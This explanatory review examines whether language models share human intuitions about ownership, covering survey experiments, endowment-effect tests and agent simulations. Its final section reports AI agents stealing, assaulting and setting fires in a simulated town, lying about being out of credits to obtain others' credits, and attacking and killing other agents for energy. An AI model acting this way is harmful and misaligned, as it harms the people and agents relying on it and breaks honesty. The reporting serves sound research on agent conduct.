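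The researchers recruited adults in China through online platforms and kept the answers of 108 people, each of whom judged all 42 disputes. They asked participants for intuitive, not legal, judgments of who owned the object, "rather than simply who currently possesses, uses, or looks after it".

Xiao and colleagues then gave the same Chinese text to 24 model configurations. The oldest was GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and the newer ones included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Each model judged every dispute five times, starting afresh each time, and returned only the scores.

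To compare two answers, the researchers converted the points to shares and calculated the total variation distance, d = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares that the two answers give to claimant i. Suppose one respondent gives Anna all 100 points, and another gives her 70 and Beth 30. The shares differ by 0.3 for each claimant, so the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. This means 30 of the 100 points would have to move to make the answers identical. Similarity is one minus the average distance across the disputes.

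Two people's ownership judgments had an average similarity of 0.700, and a person's and a model's had almost the same, 0.698. Judgments from two different models were much more similar, at 0.829. Averaging each model's five answers could have caused part of that similarity, but models were still more alike than people when the researchers compared single answers.

The match between the first pair of figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can be moderately similar to everyone by giving middling answers. Suppose three people judge a dispute between two claimants, and they give the first claimant 0, 50 and 100 points respectively. Their average similarity to each other is 0.33. A model that answered 50 would have an average similarity to them of 0.67, although only one of the three shares its view.

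The models in the experiment tended to compromise by giving every claimant something, whereas people were readier to name a single owner. Xiao and colleagues used normalised entropy to measure how evenly each answer divided the points, with 0 meaning one claimant gets everything and 1 meaning all get equal shares. People averaged 0.506, about the score of an 89–11 split between two claimants. Models averaged 0.788, about the score of a 76–24 split.

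The models' answers also differed less from one another than people's did. Along the main dimensions on which people differed, the variance among models was about a third as large.

### Where people agree and where they split

An average can hide a split between two camps, so Xiao and colleagues also sorted the disputes by whether most respondents shared one judgment, formed separate groups that each agreed internally, or gave scattered answers. Models shared one judgment in 28 of the 42 disputes, and people did in 18. Models formed separate groups in only 5 disputes, compared with 14 for people. Answers scattered in 9 disputes among models and 10 among people.

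People and models never both split into separate groups over the same dispute. People split in 14 disputes. The models agreed on one answer in 11 of these, and their answers were scattered in the other 3. The table gives the central answers for some of the disputes. Where it lists more than one number, respondents split into groups, and each number is one group's central answer.

| Dispute | Points for | People | Models |
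|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit woven from another person's grass | Maker | 90 | 80 |
| Sword forged from another person's iron | Maker | 14 or 70 | 70 |
| Tent that a couple shared | Partner who bought it | 51 or 100 | 70 |
| Amber uncovered by one person and picked up by another | Person who picked it up | 100 | 40 or 70 |
| Cottage occupied and repaired for many years | Original owner | 89 | 45 |
| Piano given for a music class that never took place | Donor | 85 | 15 or 60 |
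| Lost dog cared for by its finder for years | Original owner | Scattered | 40 or 65 |

The models failed to reproduce human disagreement about the sword and the tent in two different ways. For the sword, the models gave the same answer as the larger group of people, who favoured the maker. None matched the minority who favoured the owner of the iron. For the tent, some people thought the partners owned it almost equally, and others thought it belonged entirely to the partner who had bought it. The models gave the buyer 70 points, near the middle of the gap between the two groups.

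### Disputes about who has possession

In the amber story, a person searching a public beach digs a piece of amber out of the wet sand, but a wave washes it away before they can pick it up. Someone else, who knows nothing of this, later finds the amber nearby and takes it. The central human answer was to give the later finder all 100 points. Not everyone answered this way, but people agreed enough to count as having one shared judgment. That judgment fits the usual verdict in the butterfly case, since the first person came close to possessing the amber but never held it.

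The models split into two groups. One gave the person who picked up the amber 70 points, and the other gave that person only 40, so most of the ownership went to someone who had never held it. The pineapple experiment may help explain this, since people there also gave credit for making a thing available. But it is hard to see why models would give that credit so much more weight than the participants did in the same story.

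The split also matters for agents that might have to settle such a dispute between themselves. Models usually agreed with each other more than people did, which should help them coordinate. Over the amber, though, the models lacked the clear rule that people had. If agents acted on these judgments, one from the first group would expect the person holding the amber to keep it, while one from the second might expect that person to give it up.

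The amber case suggests that models give possession less weight than people do, but the cottage case suggests the opposite. The cottage's owner inherits it and keeps the documents. Another person believes it is abandoned, moves in, and lives there for many years, repairing it and paying for its upkeep. The neighbours come to regard the occupier as the owner. People gave the original owner 89 points. The models gave the original owner 45, which left the occupier with a slightly larger share.

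Models also favoured people who found lost objects and kept them for years more than human participants did. In another story, a man borrows a music box and sells it to an unsuspecting buyer. Neither people nor models agreed among themselves about this case, but people leaned more strongly towards the original owner.

A tendency to split evenly explains some of these differences. When people award nearly everything to one side, such as the amber's finder or the cottage's old owner, a respondent who likes to split will give that side less. But it cannot explain answers that cross the midpoint, which reverse the human verdict as well as soften it. One group of models gave the amber's finder 40 points, and the central answer for the cottage's old owner was 45. For the piano, one group gave the donor 15 points, while people gave 85.

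The models seem to have treated possession as one consideration among several and weighed it differently than the Chinese participants did. They did not consistently favor either the holder or the first possessor.

### How judgments change with the facts

A model might give more or fewer points than people and still respond to the same facts. To check this, Xiao and colleagues compared how average scores changed across related disputes. People gave makers less when the borrowed or donated material was more valuable. The maker's share was 43 points lower for a gold necklace than for the grass rabbit among people, and 21 points lower among models.

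When others had come to accept a later holder as the owner, models gave that holder 16 points more than in comparable disputes without such public recognition, while people gave about 4 points less. Casiraghi and colleagues had found that witnesses help a claimant, but their witnesses supported the person who came first. The Chinese participants may have felt that neighbours cannot take away an earlier owner's rights by accepting someone else as the owner.

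People and models also differed over living things. People gave much more to someone who had cared for a lost dog for years than to someone who had kept a lost object, as though the care itself created a claim. Models made a much smaller distinction, although they matched people well when the dog belonged to a couple who were separating. Models also gave the caregiver of a companion robot more points than people did. When the dispute was about a plant instead, people gave the caregiver 11 points more than in the robot story, and models gave 4 fewer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models may treat the robot as more alive than the plant, while people do the reverse.

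These comparisons show that models and people respond differently to certain pairs of stories, but not which detail is responsible. The rabbit, the sword and the necklace differ in the kind of work and the finished product as well as in the value of the material, and stories with public recognition also differ in other ways from those without it.

### Does resemblance show inheritance?

Human and model answers are broadly alike, as we would expect if models had absorbed property norms from text. But a model could also reach a humanlike answer by reasoning about the story, and many of the configurations had their reasoning modes switched on. It takes little knowledge of custom to see that someone who spent days forging a sword has some claim to it.

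Cases are more informative when the possible sources of a judgment point to different answers. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) uses such cases to study negligence, the legal question of whether someone took reasonable care. Legal textbooks emphasise costs and benefits, whereas ordinary people are influenced more by what others normally do. The models showed the same pattern as ordinary people. This suggests that they had learned from everyday discussion and were not simply reciting doctrine, although the experiment did not trace the judgments to any particular text.

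The possession disputes allow a rough comparison between everyday opinion and law, although Xiao and colleagues did not set out to separate the two. Many legal systems let a long-term occupier acquire property through adverse possession, and a model trained on a lot of text about this doctrine might well favour the cottage's occupier more than ordinary people do. The amber dispute does not fit this explanation, because some models favoured the person who lost the amber to the wave, while courts, like most people, usually side with the person who captures a thing over the person who was pursuing it. Legal writing may therefore explain why models departed from human judgment about the cottage, but it probably does not explain why they did so about the amber.

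Models might also resemble the people whose writing they were trained on, so models from Chinese developers might be closer to the Chinese participants if they were trained on more Chinese text. Xiao and colleagues compared each model's answers with the whole spread of human answers using energy distance, where 0 means identical. Qwen 3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was by far the closest, at 0.187. The ten models from Chinese developers averaged 0.30 and the other fourteen averaged 0.36. But those fourteen include five of the seven oldest models, and without the seven oldest the averages are 0.30 and 0.32. This is little evidence of a national difference, but it does not rule one out, because developers in different countries probably train on much of the same text.

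Some ownership rules appear to be widespread, so rules that vary between cultures would make a better test. *Ownership-attributing intuitions are cross-culturally shared* (Białek, Stefanczyk and colleagues, 2024) studied 79 children of the Dani, an indigenous people of Papua. Like children in Western countries, they inferred ownership from permission and territory, although they did not infer it from seeing someone with an object first. Views about labour vary more. In research reviewed by Li and Dong, Japanese adults were readier than British adults to give a modified object to the person who had worked on it, while Chinese adults in another experiment favoured the original possessor. Researchers could put the same dispute to a model in Japanese, English and Chinese. If its answers differed between languages as the three populations' answers do, reasoning about the story would be a poor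 explanation, because the story would be the same each time.

Another open question is which stage of training produced the judgments. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven base models already represented moral language differently from language about ordinary social norms, and that post-training altered some of these distinctions. Pretraining can therefore supply broad moral categories, but the experiment did not examine ownership. Xiao and colleagues tested only post-trained models. Their tendency to divide things evenly could well come from post-training, if raters prefer answers that acknowledge both sides. Comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model on the 42 disputes would help settle this.

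Models and people may reach the same verdict from different values. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), models agreed strongly with people about whether to report someone, but the importance they gave to care tended to move in the opposite direction from people's. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models drew on different moral values than a representative sample of people did, and that the gap was wider in more capable models. If the same is true of property, different values could explain why respondents broadly agreed about the grass rabbit but disagreed about the gold necklace.

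Inheritance is the best explanation of the broad resemblance between models' and people's judgements about ownership. Scholars disagree about whether human ideas of ownership are cultural inventions or have natural roots, as Friedman explains in *Ownership* (2025). Boyer's *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* (2023) traces them to two mental systems, one for competing over resources and the other for cooperating with people. Language models did not evolve either system and have never needed to defend food or trade with a neighbour. Wherever human intuitions came from, a model that shares them most likely got them from people's writing or from people's ratings of its answers. Inheritance does not explain the differences between models' and people's judgements, which could come from post-training, the models' own reasoning or how the researchers posed the question.

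Xiao and colleagues are cautious for similar reasons. They do not attribute the differences between models to training alone, because they used different sampling settings for different models and accessed some through outside services. Five answers per dispute give only a rough picture of what a model might say, and a model could perhaps describe other human viewpoints if asked. All the participants were in China, and most of the disputes concern everyday objects. Only a few, such as those over a phone number and a company's social media account, resemble the files and accounts that software agents handle.

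### From judging to acting

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a robot that uses ownership directly to decide how to act. It stores explicit rules, such as one against throwing away anything that someone owns, and an estimate of who owns each object. Suppose it is 75 per cent sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, and someone tells it to clear the table. It leaves the wallet alone if 75 per cent is above the threshold its user has set, and otherwise throws it away. Anyone who knows the robot's rules, estimates and threshold can predict what it will do.

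A language-model agent usually has no such threshold. It may give a wallet's owner 100 points in a questionnaire and still take the money when a task rewards doing so. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the judgments they recorded guide behaviour, and they propose interactive tasks in which a model would have to seek permission or use disputed resources.

People who judge that something belongs to someone else do not always leave it alone either. *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies* describes an experiment with 152 children aged five to seven from four societies. The researchers marked some items as belonging to each child in a pair and let the children collect them. When the other child was present, most children took only their own items. When the other child was away, some children in every society still left the other child's items alone, but how many did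 so varied considerably between societies.

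## Do language models value a thing more once they hold it?

People tend to ask more to give up a thing they hold than they would pay to get it. Economists call this the *endowment effect*, which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler demonstrated in 1990 with everyday goods such as mugs. In the classic design, an experimenter gives mugs to a random half of a group and asks each owner for the lowest price they would accept. The others name the highest price they would pay. Suppose the owners average $7 and the others $4. Because chance decided who got a mug, both halves should like mugs equally well, so the $3 gap probably comes from having one. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Owners see giving up the mug as a loss, while buyers see getting it as a gain.

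Respect for possession could rest on this effect rather than on an arbitrary cue. In the Hawk-Dove game, even a small difference in value can lead a naive population towards "holders win", but it was hard to see why a butterfly should value a hilltop more after an hour there. If holding a thing makes the holder value it more, the difference appears at once and gives the holder more reason to defend it. A language model that had absorbed this effect from human writing would already have that motive in its first contest.

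### Early tests

In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT kept avoiding questions about money, so they used a story without prices. In it, a coin collector who found an extremely rare coin two years ago has just found the only other one ever minted. The two coins are indistinguishable, and the collector has agreed to give one to a museum. Playing the collector, ChatGPT kept the coin found first in 37 of 40 trials. Of 40 people given the same story, 34 kept that coin.

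However, both coins belong to the collector, so the story compares an old possession with a new one rather than owning a coin with not owning it. The model's most common reason was sentimental value, and a collector could grow fond of a coin in two years. The model may also have been predicting what a collector would do. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues more generally that a model can reproduce a human pattern through a very different mechanism.

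A much larger survey found almost no effect in a more capable model. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models 30,000 tests covering 30 biases. Each test compares a model's answers to two similar prompts that differ in the detail meant to trigger the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, with positive scores indicating the human bias and negative scores its reverse. GPT-4o's average score for the endowment effect was within 0.06 of zero. The models also tended to favour change over leaving things as they are, the reverse of status-quo bias.

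GPT-4o scored 0.62 for loss aversion in the same survey, which is puzzling if loss aversion causes the endowment effect. But the test offered a choice between a sure gain and a gamble that could end in a loss, so a model that was only risk-averse would also have scored highly.

González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, had GPT-3.5 play members of six small-scale societies, using cultural profiles compiled from web pages. They repeated two sharing games 100 times for each society, but illustrated the endowment effect with a single example, in which an agent playing a member of the Aché, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, refused to swap a guava for some palm pith. They offered the example as a demonstration of how to pilot fieldwork. It cannot establish an effect, because the agent may have preferred guava to palm pith. A proper test would also start some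 agents with the palm pith and see whether they refused to swap too.

He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, came closer to the classic design. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3 to value items such as rare books and luxury holidays, both as an owner and as a possible buyer or neutral judge. They described six of the eight biases they tested as prevalent, including the endowment effect. But some of their scores for other biases ran in the opposite direction to the human bias, so the word "prevalent" alone does not show that the models asked for more as owners.

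### Selling for less than they would pay

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this with the classic questions in *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026). In one prompt, they described a plain white mug, told the model it had just been given the mug, and asked for the minimum price it would accept. In another, they told the model it did not own the mug and asked for the maximum it would pay. They repeated this with a notebook, a pen, an umbrella and other small goods, and subtracted the average buying price from the average selling price.

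People usually want more money to sell an item than they would pay to buy it. Under neutral wording, every model tested (two sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B) showed the opposite pattern. Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17, and its average buying price was $7.89. An agent that traded at those prices would lose $2.72 each time it bought an item and sold it again, and a trading partner who noticed could repeat the deal until the agent ran out of money.

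Tak and colleagues suspected that the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted, so they tested two other selling prompts. In one, the model had bought the item and now wanted to get rid of it. In the other, it had received the item as an unexpected gift, and someone else wanted to buy it.

They also tried to change the model's emotional state, either by telling it to act out an emotion or by adding a vector (a list of numbers) associated with that emotion to its internal activity. In people, sadness tends to lower selling prices and raise buying prices, while disgust lowers both. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average prices in dollars.

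| Emotion | Sells | Buys | Gap | Sells to get rid of it | Sells a gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 7.89 | −2.72 | 3.84 | 4.13 |
| Sadness, by prompt | 4.45 | 7.44 | −2.99 | 3.75 | 4.59 |
| Disgust, by prompt | 3.18 | 4.82 | −1.64 | 2.53 | 3.97 |
| Sadness, by vector | 5.21 | 9.95 | −4.74 | 5.23 | 3.97 |
| Disgust, by vector | 4.12 | 10.14 | −6.02 | 3.28 | 3.48 |

The selling price was below the buying price in every row, with every selling prompt. Even the gift story lowered the selling price when no emotion was added. A desire to get rid of the item therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

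Tak and colleagues suggest that post-training for helpfulness may have taught the models to name a fair price instead of one that serves their own interests. This could explain why they did not ask for more as sellers, but it does not explain a negative gap. A model that named a fair price in both roles would give the same price each time, so the gap would be zero. A negative gap requires something more like generosity, with prices that favour the other party in both roles.

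The wording could also produce the gap on its own. If a model estimates that a mug costs between $5 and $8, it may give the bottom of that range when asked for a minimum and the top when asked for a maximum, whether or not it owns the mug. Researchers could avoid this by offering owners and non-owners the same choice between the mug and a fixed sum. If owners then chose the mug more often than non-owners, the models would have an endowment effect that the original questions had hidden.

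### Why the results differ

In all of these tests, the model held the item only in a story. It had no mug to use and lost nothing by selling one. The stories also gave different reasons for attachment. The collector had owned a coin for two years, while the seller in Tak and colleagues' test had only just received the mug. An agent with a computing budget or a half-finished job comes closer to really holding something, because losing it changes what the agent can do next.

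*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) gave agents money to spend, though still only within a prompt. The agents bid in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. They bid too little on average. When the prompt gave them a starting sum and described payment as coming out of it, average underbidding grew from 2.67 to 3.40. The paper describes this as the opposite of what a simple account of loss aversion would predict, but a bidder reluctant to part with money it already held might also bid less. The results were noisy, so they provide little support for either reading.

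Role-play can change the answer as well. The models playing the coin collector and the Aché agent may have given answers that suited those roles. He and Liu found that a personality prompt could greatly change another bias, anchoring, in which an earlier number or decision influences a later judgement. The smaller Llama 3 model scored 0.06 for anchoring without a personality and 0.84 when told to be neurotic. Tak and colleagues' neutral prompts assigned no character, so their result is a better guide to how a model behaves by default.

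A model might also recognise a famous experiment and reproduce its published result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this by adapting Asch's conformity experiment. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it did so in 83 per cent of trials, or 39 per cent when invented symbols replaced the familiar lines. Two Llama models hardly changed. Bose did not report an endowment test, but a model might recognise one from the mug, the best-known object in endowment research. A model imitating the published result should have asked more as a seller. The models that priced the mug did the reverse, so imitation is unlikely to explain their prices.

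Model size explains less. Both sizes of Qwen3 had a negative gap, and Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between size and overall bias. Reasoning before answering may matter more. Tak and colleagues found that it moved models towards maximising expected winnings, and that Qwen3 showed little loss aversion when it reasoned. Reasoning could therefore remove the usual cause of an endowment effect, but that would bring the gap to zero, not below it.

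These results come from models that are old or small by current standards. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models available in June 2026, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it measured attitudes to risk rather than the endowment effect. Each model chose between investments with different expected returns and levels of risk, without reasoning first. All twelve were risk averse and ranked the investments consistently. But the strength of their preferences could change when the researchers moved an option in the list or added a clearly worse third option. An endowment effect also changes how much a chooser values something, so a test for it on these models would have to separate the effect of ownership from these effects of presentation.

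Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion. A developer could perhaps add or remove an endowment effect in the same way. If so, the effect could appear in a finished model without having come from human writing, or be missing even though the writing contained it.

### A norm without the valuation

If models had inherited all human attitudes to possessions, they should show the endowment effect as well as humanlike judgements about ownership. The test closest to the classic design found a negative gap, which is evidence that the models tested did not inherit all of these attitudes.

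Text can influence how a model weighs gains and losses. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model the abstract of one of three research reviews. The reviews estimated that people weigh a loss 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as an equal gain. The models then accepted or rejected bets on a coin toss. The higher the estimate in the abstract, the more loss aversion the models showed, even when the text described loss aversion as a bias. But the prompt told the models to use only the information provided, so they may have been following instructions. The experiment also changed only the prompt, not what the models had learned in training.

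A person can respect other people's possessions without showing the endowment effect, which concerns how she values her own. She might sell her bicycle cheaply and still leave her neighbour's alone. The norm is also likely to be more explicit in training text. People often write that stealing is wrong or that a seat is taken, but a single story rarely shows the endowment effect, because it is a difference between the average prices of two groups. A model could therefore learn to respect possession much more easily than to place extra value on its own things.

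But stories and advertisements contain many sellers who ask for more than buyers offer. A base model might reproduce that gap, and post-training for helpfulness might then remove or reverse it. Putting the mug questions to base and post-trained versions of the same model would test this. If only the base model asked for more as a seller than it offered as a buyer, that would suggest post-training had overwritten part of what the model inherited from human text.

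A model may also describe an owner's feelings without acting on them. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that the feelings ten models reported about gaining and losing money were systematic but not fully tied to their choices. It suggests that models may learn what outcomes are worth from the way people talk, which leans positive, even though losses weigh more in experience. So a model could write convincingly about someone who cannot bear to sell a mug and still sell its own for $5.

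The negative gap also makes it harder to explain respect for possession by how much holders value their things. If intruders value a prize more than holders do, the Hawk-Dove argument reverses, and a naive population moves towards the rule that holders give way. Agents that valued goods as Qwen3-4B did, and learned only from contests, would tend towards that rule. If such agents instead respected each other's holdings from the start, a norm learned in training would be a more likely explanation than attachment to their own things. This inference assumes that the price a model puts on an imaginary mug predicts how hard it would compete for a file it was using, which these experiments did not test.

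## Do agents leave others' holdings alone when they can take them?

In some simulations, language-model agents hold things they need to keep going, such as food or credits, and can take them from each other. Their choices are better evidence of conduct than answers to a questionnaire, where a model loses nothing by naming a low price for an imaginary mug. An agent that takes nothing may have inherited a norm against taking what others hold, but it may instead be obeying a rule in its prompt or avoiding harm to others in general, whether or not property is involved. It may also never have considered taking anything.

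### A town with a tool for stealing

In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ten agents live together in a simulated town for 15 days. Each agent has a name, a profession, a memory and more than 120 tools, which are commands for actions like moving, talking and voting. Its energy drains constantly, and it dies if it runs out. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant.

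Agents can get credits more quickly by stealing, using a tool that takes all of a nearby agent's credits, up to ten, and sends the thief home to hide. Every turn, each agent receives a prompt that lists stealing alongside earning, spending and giving, and describes it as illegal, risky and likely to damage relationships. The tool's description adds that the victim and any bystanders will know who did it. Agents can also punch or threaten each other and set fire to buildings, and the prompts describe assault and arson as crimes too.

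The researchers ran five copies of the town from late March to mid-April 2026. Four copies each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The rules, professions and starting credits were the same in all five. The crime counts below come from *Emergence World*, a post by Emergence AI, the company that built the town, and the rates come from Akkil and colleagues.

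| Model | Crimes in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.04 |

The rule alone cannot explain why the Claude agents didn't steal, because agents running on other models read the same rule and broke it. Either Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeys rules more reliably, or it had some further reason not to steal. In the Claude town, Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, stole from no one even though its role description includes the advice "Take what you can".

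GPT-5-mini's low count is much weaker evidence that agents respect their neighbours' credits. Its agents cast no votes, and only 21 per cent of the town's ordinary tools had three or more users, compared with 73 per cent in the Claude town. All ten agents died within a week because they did not do what they needed to survive, such as recharging their energy.

In the violent towns, agents still talked about theft much as people do. On the Grok town's first day, Flora, the resource strategist, said that "tax evaders pay first" and then took credits from Anchor, the conflict mediator. Anchor called Flora a thief and demanded double the amount back. In the Gemini town, one agent complained about a real theft of five credits, and another filed a complaint that falsely denied a third agent's thefts. Flora presented stealing as tax collection and Anchor asked for damages, so the model behind them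 both had evidently learned the norm. Baines and colleagues had to use fine-tuning to create a gap between knowing a norm and acting on it, but here the gap appeared without fine-tuning.

The figures come from one run of each town. The researchers ran each set-up several times and found the same broad pattern, but they do not claim that the choice of model caused the differences. They also used cheaper models rather than the developers' best. Emergence AI announced a second season in the project's code repository, *Emergence World*, with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4, but it does not appear to have published any results from it.

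### The mixed town

In the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues counted 237 violations, of which only 24 were thefts. The table groups their counts by model. They label one column only "Viol.", but it must cover assaults and threats, because the figures don't add up to 237 otherwise.

| Model | Agents | Assaults and threats | Thefts | Arsons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 144 | 20 | 55 |
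| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. On theft alone, the Grok and Claude agents are hard to tell apart. The Grok agents stole once in 2,277 actions and the Claude agents twice in 8,168, while the Gemini agents stole roughly once in every 260. Some of the counts are uncertain. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes for the Gemini agents' town, and an appendix to the paper lists 56 arsons by Flora where the main table lists 28.

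Grok's violation rate was less than a tenth of what it had been in its own town. Akkil and colleagues call such shifts normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. They attribute Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority", but they also describe the Claude agents as living among a "high-violation majority". In their table, eight of the ten agents committed 21 violations in total, so most agents were fairly peaceful even though the town as a whole was not.

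The agents' jobs may explain part of Grok's change. Anchor's assigned role is to provoke conflict, including through physical confrontation, and Flora's is to control how credits move. Both were heavily involved in the Grok town's early violence, but Gemini rather than Grok ran them in the mixed town. Jobs do not explain everything, though. Kade, the risk researcher, committed violations in 3.6 per cent of actions when Grok ran it in the Grok town, and in 0.07 per cent when Claude ran it in the mixed town.

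Kade committed both of the Claude thefts. Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the town library twice. On the tenth day, Kade confronted Flora about the fires and then stole from Flora twice. The thefts seem better described as retaliation than as a sign that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, which is how Emergence AI's post treats them. An agent that had picked up stealing as a local custom would probably have robbed whoever was convenient, but Kade robbed only Flora. Retaliation also fits a human property norm quite well, since people who would never rob a neighbour may feel entitled to take something from one who has burned their house down.

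Kade's lack of violations in the Claude town is also weak evidence that the mixed town changed Kade's behavior. In the mixed town, Kade committed three violations in 4,122 actions. At that rate, Kade would average 1.3 violations in the 1,826 actions it took in the Claude town. If violations occurred independently, it would have about a one-in-four chance of committing none.

### False pleas of poverty

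An agent can also get someone else's credits by lying. Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions from the five towns and flag possible deception, then checked the flags against the record of credit transfers and other logs. In the most common confirmed lie, an agent that still had credits told others that it had none and would shut down unless they sent one. There were 18 confirmed cases of this lie in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town.

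Counting messages exaggerates the difference, because a lie told to five agents counts five times. The Claude town's 29 flagged messages came from about six episodes, and 11 of the messages were from openly declared experiments with false claims. In the mixed town, none of the confirmed lies came from a Claude agent. Still, some agents in the Claude town were willing to get credits by deceit, although none of them ever used the tool for stealing. A neighbour who gives away a credit to save a life has not agreed to give it to an agent that already has enough credits to recharge.

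Akkil and colleagues list deception among the acts they prohibited, but the prompts and town constitution they reproduce name only assault, theft and arson as crimes. The Claude agents therefore avoided every act the prompts called criminal, but some took advantage of their neighbours by lying, which the prompts did not mention. Obedience to a stated rule would produce this pattern, whereas a general respect for what others hold should have discouraged the lies as well. But people often judge a beggar's lie less harshly than a theft, so a norm inherited from human writing could also discourage theft more strongly than lying.

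### Agents with no rule against taking

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no rules of conduct and no goal, not even survival. They placed the agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food. An agent uses two units of energy when it moves and one when it stays put. It gains 50 when it steps onto an energy source, and it dies if it runs out. In the prompt, the researchers told agents that they could share energy with others they could see, or "attack and kill" them to get their energy.

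In the harshest version, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and the grid has no energy sources. An agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps. Taking the other's energy at the start would roughly double that, but the agent would still die.

Masumori and Ikegami report percentages and do not state how many trials they ran. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, and the standard deviations they give for sharing fit six trials, so the table shows the number of trials out of six. In the "game" version, they added one sentence to the prompt telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

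| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" | Shared | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o's attack rate of 83.3 per cent is five attacks in six trials. Six trials without an attack are also weak evidence that a model rarely attacks, because an agent that attacked in 39 per cent of such situations would still have a one in twenty chance of making no attacks in six. The two Claude models made no attacks in 24 trials between them, so if they share the same attack rate, it is unlikely to be much above 12 per cent.

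Neither obedience to a rule nor fear of revenge can explain why the Claude models never attacked. The prompt did not forbid attacks, and the victim would be dead, with no one else there to retaliate. In Emergence World, by contrast, the prompt warned agents that victims would know who had robbed them. But the Claude models could take another agent's energy only by killing it, so a strong aversion to killing would produce Claude 3.5 Haiku's behavior even without any regard for property.

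One attacking agent announced, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The apology suggests that the model treated the attack as needing an excuse, and the excuse it gave was necessity. Many people would accept that excuse from a starving hiker who broke into an empty cabin for food, but few would accept it from one who killed the owner. Masumori and Ikegami think that models pick up habits of survival from human writing, which is full of people struggling to stay alive. If so, the attacking models may have learned both the norm and the occasions for breaking it from human text.

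Agents sometimes attacked even without scarcity. In a larger simulation that ran for 1,000 steps with up to 60 agents and regular supplies of energy, GPT-4o shared often but also attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked more when it shared less. A model's willingness to share is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will also take from others.

### Agents that were told to rob

An earlier simulation had far more robbery, but its prompts called for it. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents would submit to a sovereign to escape a war of all against all, as the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued people do. GPT-3.5 Turbo controlled nine agents, each with two units of food and ten of land. Each simulated day, an agent ate one unit of food and could farm, trade, donate or rob.

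The agents had little need to rob. Farming ten units of land yielded between zero and ten units of food, with an average of five, and an agent ate one unit a day. Yet before a sovereign emerged, robberies made up 39.1 per cent of all actions, averaged over 85 runs. No agent donated anything in any run. The prompts explain much of the robbery. They described the agents as self-centred and not "restrained by any ethical considerations", and they required any agent with less than one unit of food to rob.

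Holders fought back against about four robberies in five. A holder that gave in became the robber's permanent subordinate. It could no longer refuse the robber's demands but could expect protection against other agents. Eventually every agent was under a single superior. This took 21 days in one run, but more than 90 on average when agents could remember only the previous day, apparently because they kept forgetting that they had lost. Once all were under one superior, robbery fell to 3.7 per cent of actions, while trade rose from 13.2 to 22.8 per cent.

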